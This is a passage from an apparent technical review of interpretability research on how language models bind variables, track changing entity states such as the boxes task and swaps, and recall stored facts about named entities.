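Favouring early lines works well because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. In that phase, the model was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Training runs from six random starting points all went through the same phases.

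To see how the trained model finds the answer, Wu and colleagues copied each program, changing the digit at the start of the relevant chain. They then patched vectors from the copy into the original run, one location at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to the new digit. When the answer was not on an early line, the value moved along the chain. In the example, it would go from "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", then to the "z" in the question and finally to the colon. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 carried it across the links, and heads in layer 11 brought it to the colon. One head in layer 8 worked on two different links, so the model reuses at least some components from step to step.

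In four-step programs, which had the longest chains, patching stopped having an effect after the second link, although the model still answered correctly. The information may be spread over several tokens there, so that replacing one vector isn't enough.

Wu and colleagues also found separate directions for the digit and for the variable's name. Swapping only the digit directions between programs had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions 87%. This is good evidence that the model represents a variable separately from its value. But the model doesn't seem to keep a table of all the variables, as a computer would. When they trained probes to read such a table from the vector at the end of each line, the best probe got only 31% of the assigned values right. The probes read one vector at a time, so they could have missed a table spread across many tokens.

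#### The shortcut that stayed

The line 1 shortcut persisted, while the line 2 shortcut faded. When the answer is on line 1, attention usually copies the digit straight to the final colon in the first layers, and patching there worked over 80% of the time throughout training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the chain-following mechanism developed on top of the line 1 shortcut and overrides it only when necessary.

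This differs from the usual account of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise after long training and drops its earlier shortcuts. It also causes errors. Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. It remained accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. So the model failed on what looks like the easiest case, even though it had a more general method available. These errors didn't show up on the ordinary test set because all its programs had the length the model was trained on.

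### Variables in pretrained models

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) conducted an early search for variables in a pretrained model in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. They gave LLaMA-13B simple arithmetic problems with the variables x and y and looked for the components that copy the value of x to the last token. Patching these components from a problem with a different x should change the answer to match that problem, while patching them from a problem with a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, should leave the answer unchanged.

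An automated search over 1,640 components selected nine attention heads and one MLP. On new problems, these components passed the two tests 84% and 82% of the time. The search had used only addition and subtraction, but the same components also scored 84% and 91% on tests with multiplication. When Davies and colleagues searched using only the test with a different x, they mostly found late components that seemed to carry the finished answer. The study used only 90 test examples and checked only the first digit of each answer. It also doesn't explain how the heads find x rather than y.

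Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied abstract rules in Llama3-70B. Their prompts gave two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, made of randomly chosen words, and then an unfinished third example. The model completed it correctly 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe three groups of heads:

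- **Symbol abstraction heads** compare the words within an example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
- **Symbolic induction heads** use the marks from the earlier examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- **Retrieval heads** find the word that currently fills that role, much as a lookback follows a pointer to its payload.

The main test compared prompts like "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" (illustrative words). Both end in "cat", but "cat" is A in the first and B in the second. Patching the heads' output from one kind of prompt into the other moved the model towards the answer given by the source prompt's rule. Removing these heads quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, while removing other heads from the same layers did so only when almost all were gone.

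It is less clear that A and B are variables here. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest that the abstraction heads pass on a word's position within its example. In that case, "A" could just mean "the first word", and the induction heads could be carrying the instruction "repeat the first word". The induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which encode the task a prompt asks for. With two patterns and two roles, the experiment can't distinguish variables from positions and task instructions.

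### New names, longer chains and equal values

The hardest test of a variable in the classical sense is whether it works with unfamiliar items. Wu and colleagues left 10% of the letter-digit combinations out of training, and the model handled them as well as the combinations it was trained on. But it had seen every letter and every digit in other combinations, so this test is easier than inflecting an unknown verb.

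Li and Webb set a harder test with the ABA and ABB patterns. In some of their training sets, half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, and the test reversed these roles. Transformers with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with a much larger vocabulary still followed the rule. A network can therefore learn to use a token in a role that the token never filled in training, but whether it does depends on the training data. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on arithmetic in which the tokens change meaning from one sequence to the next. The models were nearly perfect and also succeeded on algebraic groups that were not in the training data.

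Wu and colleagues trained their model on chains of at most four steps, but it remained accurate on chains of up to 13, as long as the answer wasn't on one of the first two lines. If a value crosses one link per layer, a 12-layer model shouldn't be able to follow a 13-step chain. The model might join several parts of the chain in parallel. It might also be choosing among very few candidates. If these programs kept their usual 16 assignments, a 13-step chain leaves only three other lines, so at most four digits can appear. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

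Two variables with the same value are hard to test for a different reason. If a and d are both 4, a model that confuses them still answers correctly. Patching can expose the mistake, because changing a's 4 should leave d unchanged. The programs in Wu and colleagues' study each contain about five digits, so most probably contain a repeat. The patching results are therefore some evidence that the model keeps such variables apart, although Wu and colleagues didn't report these cases separately. In Smolensky's scheme, looking up a variable's value still works when two values are equal, but looking up which variable has the value 4 returns a blend of a and d.

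### Where the disagreement is about the word

In Wu and colleagues' model, the same heads carry whichever digit is in the program, which fits the requirement that a rule apply regardless of the value. Researchers can also recover part of the binding because names and digits have separate directions. The evidence that bindings can be recovered from pretrained models is weaker. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B, occurrences of the same variable cluster together whatever the surrounding code. But the analysis used only dimensions that a probe had selected for telling the variables apart, and the clusters could just reflect which letter the model was reading.

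Language models only approximately meet the requirement that rules treat every value alike. Yang and colleagues found that the abstraction and induction heads they identified still carry some information about the particular words. They suggest that this could explain why language models reason better about some content than about other content with the same logical form, but their experiments didn't test this explanation.

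Other parts of the dispute are mostly about how to define a variable. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a complex representation to literally contain its parts. No single cell in Smolensky's grid represents John, but we can recover his representation from the grid, and a network can use it in later steps. Another patching experiment could not settle whether that counts as having parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found structures like Smolensky's, up to a linear transformation, in a wide range of models. It argues that symbols are central to how these networks work, but that the networks don't implement a classical system because the match is only approximate.

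Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of systematicity goes beyond terminology. Li and Webb's results partly support them because the same architecture learned an abstract rule from varied data and a shortcut from narrow data, so the architecture doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. But the results also show that a network can learn to behave systematically without a built-in symbol system, and when it does, varied training data is a large part of the explanation.

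## What happens when bindings change

Almost all the texts described so far state each fact once and never change it. The usual test of entity tracking, where facts do change, is the boxes task from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations. PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes an object out, and MOVE transfers an object from one box to another.

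Suppose the peach starts in Box 1, the apple in Box 0 and the jar in Box 2. The text continues "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1." and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The model has to name the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order, and nothing else.

Each operation changes at most two of the seven boxes, so a model that ignores the operations and repeats the initial contents is often right. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the box the model is asked about.

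### Early results

Two years before the boxes task, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) looked for changing states inside two earlier models, BART and T5. Each text described beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A linear probe on the models' vectors identified the final contents of about 75% of beakers. Always guessing that a beaker hadn't changed would be right for 62.7% of them.

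Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They copied the vectors for the second beaker from a text in which that beaker is emptied into a text in which the first beaker is emptied. After the change, 75% of the next instructions T5 wrote were compatible with both beakers being empty, compared with 38% before.

Kim and Schuster reanalysed the probe results and found that in 87.6% of cases the beaker had either kept its initial contents or ended up empty. A probe can get the second kind right by detecting an instruction to drain the beaker. The probe was right in 86.8% of these two easy kinds of case and only 3.1% of the others. The copying experiment has a similar weakness because it involved only emptied beakers.

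The same result also may not hold in newer models. BART and T5 read their input with an encoder, in which every token can attend to later ones, so the vector at a beaker's first description can include a change described afterwards. This is impossible in models such as Llama and Gemma, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

On the boxes task, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. A GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, did better and was still right more than 25% of the time after seven operations on the same box. Kim and Schuster suspected that the difference came from code in the training data, since writing correct code requires tracking what each variable currently holds. Other GPT-3.5 models also beat the GPT-3 models, including one trained on code but not on human feedback.

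In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this by comparing open base models with versions further trained on code. Code training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek at 7 billion, but made little difference to the smallest Llama 2 and to Gemma. The best model, CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, scored 64.9% when at least one operation had affected the box. The code versions had also trained on hundreds of billions more tokens than their base models, so some of the gain could come from the extra training rather than from code.

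Further training on mathematics did not consistently help models track changes to bindings, even when it helped them retrieve unchanged ones. Float-7B, the model trained further on arithmetic, did much better than LLaMA-7B on boxes whose contents never changed. On boxes whose contents had changed, Float-7B scored 5.9% and LLaMA-7B scored 4.3%, and neither beat random guessing among the objects mentioned with the box.

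### How accurate newer models are

Results from 2026 range from near-perfect to near zero, depending mostly on what kind of change the model has to track.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested people and language models on short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves objects between containers. People recalled an object's final container correctly 75% of the time and chose it correctly from two options 79% of the time. A Pythia model with only 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy on the two-option version. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level of complexity.

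These stories are easier than the boxes task, where naming everything in a box requires combining several operations. Here the question is always where one object ended up, so only its last move matters, and a model can succeed by finding the last container mentioned with that object. The comparison with people is also uneven, because they had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a transformer can attend to the whole story as it answers. Still, the result makes it doubtful that tracking in general requires large models specialised in code. It doesn't show that models can learn tracking without code, since the training data of both small model families included some code.

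Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, on the boxes task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (ICML 2026). With two worked examples in the prompt, the model was right 91% of the time after one operation on the box and 57% after seven. Without examples or instructions, it was right 29% of the time after one operation and 26% after seven.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on lists of points that three people gain, lose or transfer. When the models had to give only the final number, they were right 32% of the time after three to seven updates, compared with 85% on single sums. GPT-5.2 did best, with 56 of 60 correct. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 10% right. The models averaged about 90% on texts that simply assign someone a new colour, place or status.

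That contrast also appears in newer models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates by difficulty, using variables in a program as examples:

| Type of update | Example | What the model needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | The only value |
| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | The last value |
| Changed relative to itself | x = x + 5 | The old value and the change |
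| Swapped | (x, y) = (y, x) | What each variable held just before |

The paper, from November 2026, reports that leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models do well on the first two types. On the other two, their scores drop sharply as the sequence gets longer, falling to near zero on the hardest problems, which have up to 64,000 updates.

### Updating while reading or gathering when asked

A model could track changes in two ways. It could update its representation of the world as it processes the text, so that after "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1" its vectors represent an apple in Box 1. Or it could leave the sentences as they are and combine the relevant ones when a question names a box. A person reading a story for pleasure probably does something like the first, while the second is more like searching a document for every mention of Box 1.

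Tang and colleagues tested these accounts with linear probes, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. They trained two sets of probes on the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. One set predicted where every object in the text was. The other predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question. If the model represents the location of every object, both sets should succeed.

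On objects mentioned in the text, the probes for all boxes scored below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while those for the queried box scored nearly 0.9. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. However, most mentioned objects are in other boxes, so a probe that always answered "not in this box" would also score well on the queried box. In more informative results from an appendix, the probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it. They did clearly better than guessing, but they didn't recover an accurate list of the contents.

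The model might also store the state of each box at the sentence that last changed it, rather than at the end of the prompt. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box numbers in the operations. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they placed there were correct. But they probed only the final layer. A transformer doesn't use the final layer's vectors at earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so any state that the model uses for its answer would have to be in the layers below. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the first account than the paper suggests.

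Another possibility is that the model processes the operations only when it reaches the question, but still in order, across successive layers. Probes for earlier states of the box should then work best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such pattern in either model. Earlier states were readable at around the same layers as the final one, though less accurately. This would also happen if the probes were detecting objects that the earlier and final states share. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel.

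They contrast this with a 2025 study by Li, Guo and Andreas, in which small models trained to track shuffled items did combine the steps across layers. Their explanation is that every operation in the boxes task names the object, so the model has little need to work out intermediate states.

### Adding an object

If the model gathers sentences when it is asked about a box, it could process "Put the watch into Box 1" much like "The watch is in Box 1". Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads that handle both kinds of sentence in CodeLlama-13B and found the same four roles as in the circuit for boxes whose contents don't change.

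Many of the heads that work at the end of the prompt to fetch an object from the initial description also fetch one that a PUT operation added. The heads that process the sentences mostly differ between the two circuits, but they seem to do the same job. When the researchers replaced the heads that bind object to box in one circuit with those from the other, the circuit still worked fairly well. Both circuits also pass on an object's place in the order through nearly the same directions in the vectors.

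This describes how the model produces the first object in its answer, which it got right 91% of the time. After a single PUT, it gave the complete contents only 19% of the time, because it usually named only the original objects or only the added ones.

### Removing an object

Removal is harder to explain if the model gathers every sentence about Box 2, because it would retrieve the jar along with the sentence that removes it. Some mechanism must then keep the model from naming the jar.

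Tang and colleagues first compared the scores CodeLlama-13B gives to objects when the text does and doesn't include a sentence removing one of them. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score the least, so that object fell behind the others. This happened even when the sentence removed the object from a box the question wasn't about, though the effect was weaker. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which had no special training on code, showed the same effect.

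The researchers then looked for a mark that means "removed". Using probes, they found one at the object's word and another at the box number in the removal sentence. To see which one the model uses, they erased the part of the vector that the probe reads, one layer at a time. Erasing it at the object's word in the early layers made the model name the removed object again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect.

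So the mark that matters is attached to the object and doesn't specify the box. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model treats the jar as gone from every box. This gives the right answer on the boxes task because each object in a text has a different name, and an object is only ever removed from the box it is in.

A MOVE operation combines the two mechanisms by putting a removal mark on the object and binding it to the new box. It isn't clear why the removal mark doesn't also suppress the object in its new box. Tang and colleagues couldn't find the heads that read the mark, so it is still unknown how the mark lowers the object's score.

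### Three failures this predicts

If the mark ignores the box, models should fail on texts where the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases:

- **Removal from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0." Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Two objects with the same name.** There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. After "Remove the pill from Box 0", Box 3 should still contain both.
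- **Putting an object back.** The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0, which should now contain both.

The table shows how often each model left out the object and, in those cases, how often erasing the mark in the best single layer restored the object.

| Case | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Restored | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | Restored |
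|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Putting an object back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The case with two pills is the most convincing. CodeLlama-13B often leaves out one of two objects even when nothing has been removed, so the 56% probably includes some ordinary omissions. But erasing the mark brought the pill back in nearly three quarters of the failures, which suggests that the mark caused most of them.

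Removing the hat from a box it was never in is less clearly an error. A reader might assume that the writer mixed up the box numbers and the hat is gone. The high failure rates here could partly reflect that reading, which isn't unreasonable.

Putting an object back also requires the model to use the order of the two operations. Erasing the removal mark doesn't supply that order, which may be why it rarely helped CodeLlama-13B. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed this test, so the removal mark alone can't explain its behavior. Either a later PUT outweighs the mark or the model uses the order in some other way. The 50% repair rate for Llama-3.1-70B is very weak evidence because it is based on only about three failures.

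A strength of this work is that the researchers found the mechanism first, then used it to predict errors that the standard test doesn't reveal. A model could score 100% on the original boxes task and still fail all these three cases.

### Swaps

Operations in the boxes task usually name the objects involved, but a swap can name only the boxes. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which, for example, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence is an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, and the question is what Box R now contains. The answer is the sock, which the swap sentence doesn't mention. Oh and Demberg propose that the model keeps the original bindings and redirects its search when it answers, rather than binding the sock to Box R when it reads the swap sentence. They call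 this retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

In terms of binding IDs, Box R and the rabbit share marker 0, and Box S and the sock share marker 1. The swap changes which marker the model looks for. Let $\rho(k)$ be the marker it looks for when the question is about the box with marker $k$. After the swap, $\rho(0) = 1$ and $\rho(1) = 0$, while $\rho(2)$ is still 2 for Box T.

For a question about Box R, the model starts with marker 0, changes it to 1 because of the swap, and retrieves the object with marker 1. The sock keeps its original marker.

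Oh and Demberg studied four instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied Gemma-2-9B in the most detail. Patching showed that information about the boxes passes through the swap sentence on its way to the answer, but information about the sock goes directly from the original word "sock" to the end of the prompt, in later layers. If the model had built an updated state, information about the sock should have passed through the new representation of Box R.

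They also compared two places where the model might store the updated state. Replacing the vector at the full stop after the swap sentence affected only the answer about the box that the question named in the source text. Replacing the vector at the final colon had a stronger effect that was consistent across all three boxes. So the model partly processes the swap before it reaches the question, but it doesn't seem to have worked out the complete new arrangement by then.

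#### The heads involved

Oh and Demberg used path patching to find the heads responsible, then dropped those that contributed little. They replaced every other head's output with its average and counted an answer as correct if the right object scored highest among the candidates.

| Model | Whole model | Selected heads alone | Random heads | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
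| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

One group of these heads appears to select the position to read from. To test this, the researchers used a second text with new objects and with Box S first, so the answer was the first object in the list. They copied only the group's attention pattern at the final colon into the original run. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original list, by 6.79. In a control where the second text had new objects but the same arrangement of boxes, the score of the new object hardly changed (0.26). The heads therefore carry a position to read from, like the pointer in a lookback, rather than the object itself.

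The last test changed the markers inside these heads. Shifting only the marker in the query, or only the markers in the keys, moved attention towards the other object. Shifting both should restore the match, much as Feng and Steinhardt's double swap restored the correct answers. In Gemma-2-9B, attention returned to about where it started, but the final scores remained somewhat changed.

The evidence for this matching is weaker in the other models. In Gemma-3-12B, the effects were about a tenth as large, and shifting the query changed which marker got the most attention less often than a random shift did. In the two Llama models, changing the query had little effect, and the changes to both sides didn't cancel each other out. Oh and Demberg interpret these results as the same strategy implemented differently. A more cautious reading is that the rerouting occurs in several models, but the detailed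 mechanism is clear only in Gemma-2-9B.

The main circuit also covers only one swap of single-token objects. With one swap, the rule "look in the other box that the swap sentence names" always works for the two boxes involved. One follow-up added an extra swap as a distractor and found similar results, but swapping the same box twice is harder because the second swap depends on the first.

#### How the two accounts fit together

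Both studies found that models mostly don't work out the effects of changes until they reach the question. The studies support each other because they used different methods. Tang and colleagues used probes to rule out a complete representation of the arrangement, while Oh and Demberg used interventions. The swap operation named no objects, and the model still didn't seem to build a new arrangement, which counts against the idea that models skip updating only because the operations name the objects.

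The accounts differ on how much happens in sequence. Tang and colleagues describe objects and removal marks that the model can collect all at once. A swap requires at least two steps, because the model must identify the right box before it can retrieve the object. The accounts are compatible, since they cover different operations and their main experiments used different models. Models may simply gather information in parallel when the operations allow it.

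### Depth and written reasoning

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token, however many updates the text contains. This doesn't matter when the text overwrites a value, since only the last one counts, or when it lists gains and losses, which the model can add in any order. Swaps are different because the effect of each one depends on those before it. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, standard mathematical models of transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can handle. Tracking arbitrary swaps of five items lies outside this class if, as most theorists believe, TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹. In that case, no such transformer can track these swaps correctly in texts of every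 length without writing out intermediate steps. The result doesn't specify how many swaps a particular model can track, and extra layers can raise that number. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) makes a similar argument about operations that move "the contents" of a box without naming them, since the model must first work out what the box holds.

The theory doesn't explain all the errors. Hou and colleagues tested models on gains, losses and transfers, where order doesn't affect the result, and accuracy still fell from 44% after three updates to under 1% after 100. Models evidently fail at many tasks well within the theoretical limit.

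Writing out the steps gets around the limit because each new token gets its own pass through all the layers and later tokens can attend to it. If a model writes a box's updated contents after each operation, such as "Box 1: peach, watch", it only has to look up that line and apply one change for the next operation.

When Hou and colleagues asked the same 18 models to think step by step and put the answer on the last line, accuracy on the short lists rose from 32% to 88%. Llama-3.3-70B went from 31 to 60 correct answers out of 60, and Falcon3-3B from 2 to 59. Most of the gain came from the new instructions rather than the larger limit on answer length. Some of it reflects format, because models that started to explain themselves under the smaller limit could run out of space. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60 with written steps and 0 without them, and the 0 is probably not an accurate measure of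 its tracking ability.

Tang and colleagues offer another explanation for why written steps help. In CodeLlama-13B, the mark at the box number became harder to read as the text described more operations, so they suggest that breaking the task into short pieces would keep the mark readable. However, their experiments showed that for removals the model uses the mark at the object's word, which stayed about equally readable throughout. The decline might matter for added objects, where the box number does affect the answer, but they didn't test written reasoning directly. The extra passes through the layers are a simpler explanation.

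Written steps also create a new risk, because everything after a wrong line builds on it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes two errors that become more common in ChatGPT as the number of steps grows. The model either keeps an earlier mistake or changes something that the latest step left alone. A written record makes both errors easier to spot, but the model still has to detect and correct them.

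## Looking up stored facts about a named person or thing

In the tracking tasks, the text supplied every fact the model needed. But to complete a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model has to get the answer, Seattle, from its weights, having learned it in training.

The model's weights are available at every token, so the vector at "Needle" can already carry information about Seattle before the model has processed the rest of the prompt, whereas the vector at "Bob" can't carry a country that the text gives only later.

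Many of these facts seem to be stored in the MLPs. An MLP multiplies the vector at one token by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Its neurons lie between the two matrices, and each one responds to some pattern in the input and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In an idealised example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one neuron responds to "Golden Gate Bridge", and the fact is stored in a large weight connecting that neuron to an output for "in San Francisco".

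### The standard account

For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple", the usual account has four steps:

1. Attention in the early layers combines the pieces of the name at its last token, "Music".
2. Early MLPs add many attributes associated with Beats Music to the vector there.
3. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
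4. Attention heads at that token use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the vector at "Music".

The last step resembles retrieval from a text, except that the model attends to the name itself rather than to a separate word for the attribute.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, provided much of the early evidence. They worked with GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They first ran the model normally. Then they added random noise to the name's tokens, which made the right answer less likely, and restored one internal vector at a time to its normal value. The indirect effect of a vector is the probability of the right answer $o$ that its restoration brings back:

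$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noise, one vector restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the name's last token recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. At that token, the MLP contribution peaked at 6.6 points and the attention contribution at 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a name, and conjectured that any one of those layers could hold any fact. To test this, they changed a single MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. They treated the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$ (the subject) into a value $v$ (what the model recalls about it). To make the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle return a new value $v_*$, they set

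$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other memories small.

On a test set of 10,000 facts, the model gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before such edits and 99.8% afterwards. But ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Hase and colleagues later showed that the best layers for editing a fact are often not the ones causal tracing identifies.

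### From many attributes to one

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order of the steps in recalling a fact. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it had completed correctly.

Researchers first stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the name lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. The other words mattered in earlier layers than the name did, even when the name came first in the sentence. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the name does.

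Geva and colleagues examined the vector at the name by converting it into a ranking of words, using the matrix that produces the model's output. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention's output reduced it by less than 30%.

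A word can be related to an entity without reflecting a fact about it. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure therefore shows that the vector comes to encode many associations, but not how many of them the model would output as facts.

The right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name. In GPT-2 XL, it was then the top word in what attention passed to the last token for 68.2% of prompts, and in the output of the MLPs at the last token for 31.3%. In 30.2% of the cases where attention delivered the answer, the weights of some head linked part of the name directly to the answer, so attention heads appear to store some facts as well as move them.

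### What later work changed

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, unlike in GPT-type models, early attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs do.

Evidence also counts against the idea that one layer holds a given fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a name has to pass through in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's vector through only a few layers. At the layers in between, they inserted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers for this fact.

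Recalling most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them. The necessary processing usually ended in the early to middle layers, as the standard account predicts. But for most facts the researchers also found at least one other set of layers that was sufficient, usually deeper and longer. They suggest that an edit works if it changes any necessary stage of recall, which would explain why the best place to edit a fact can differ from where the model stores it.

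*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite, because single neurons had large effects. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other things, the researchers looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. Reversing and amplifying the output of Barack Obama's neuron cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

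The researchers then replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the entity's neuron there. The right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The 63.3% figure is somewhat optimistic because they included only questions the model could answer with the name present and used the activation strength that worked best for each entity. The effects were much less consistent in models outside the Qwen family.

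The two results are compatible if the neuron identifies who the text is about and many later layers supply the facts. Yona and colleagues favour this interpretation.

### Recognising a name

A model also needs some way to detect that it has no facts about a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a mechanism in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

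Across all four types of entity, one direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men" activated the first, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men" activated the second.

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, even though the researchers had found the direction in the base model. Preventing the model from writing to that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction had a smaller effect, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own vectors. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

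These directions also affect the last step of recall. Heads that extract attributes normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to well-known names, which would make attributes harder to extract.

This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous deep learning paper he did not co-write. Internal features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them made the model decline to answer. The name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, so the model produced a plausible guess.

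How often a model can recall stored facts about a named thing depends on the model's size and on how common the topic is. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured recall of scholarly references and found that it rises along an S-shaped curve as either increases. At the bottom of the curve, models fabricate references that follow a template. Larger models mainly extend accurate recall to rarer topics.

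Credentials are also a poor guide to which people models recognise. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that wasn't in the question. On average, 92% of the models recognised a named machine learning method, but only 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The most famous prizes are an exception, since nearly all the models recognised Nobel laureates.

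### When the text contradicts memory

If a story places the Space Needle in Paris, the model has two conflicting sources for the tower's location. The text binds the tower to Paris, while the model's weights still associate it with Seattle.

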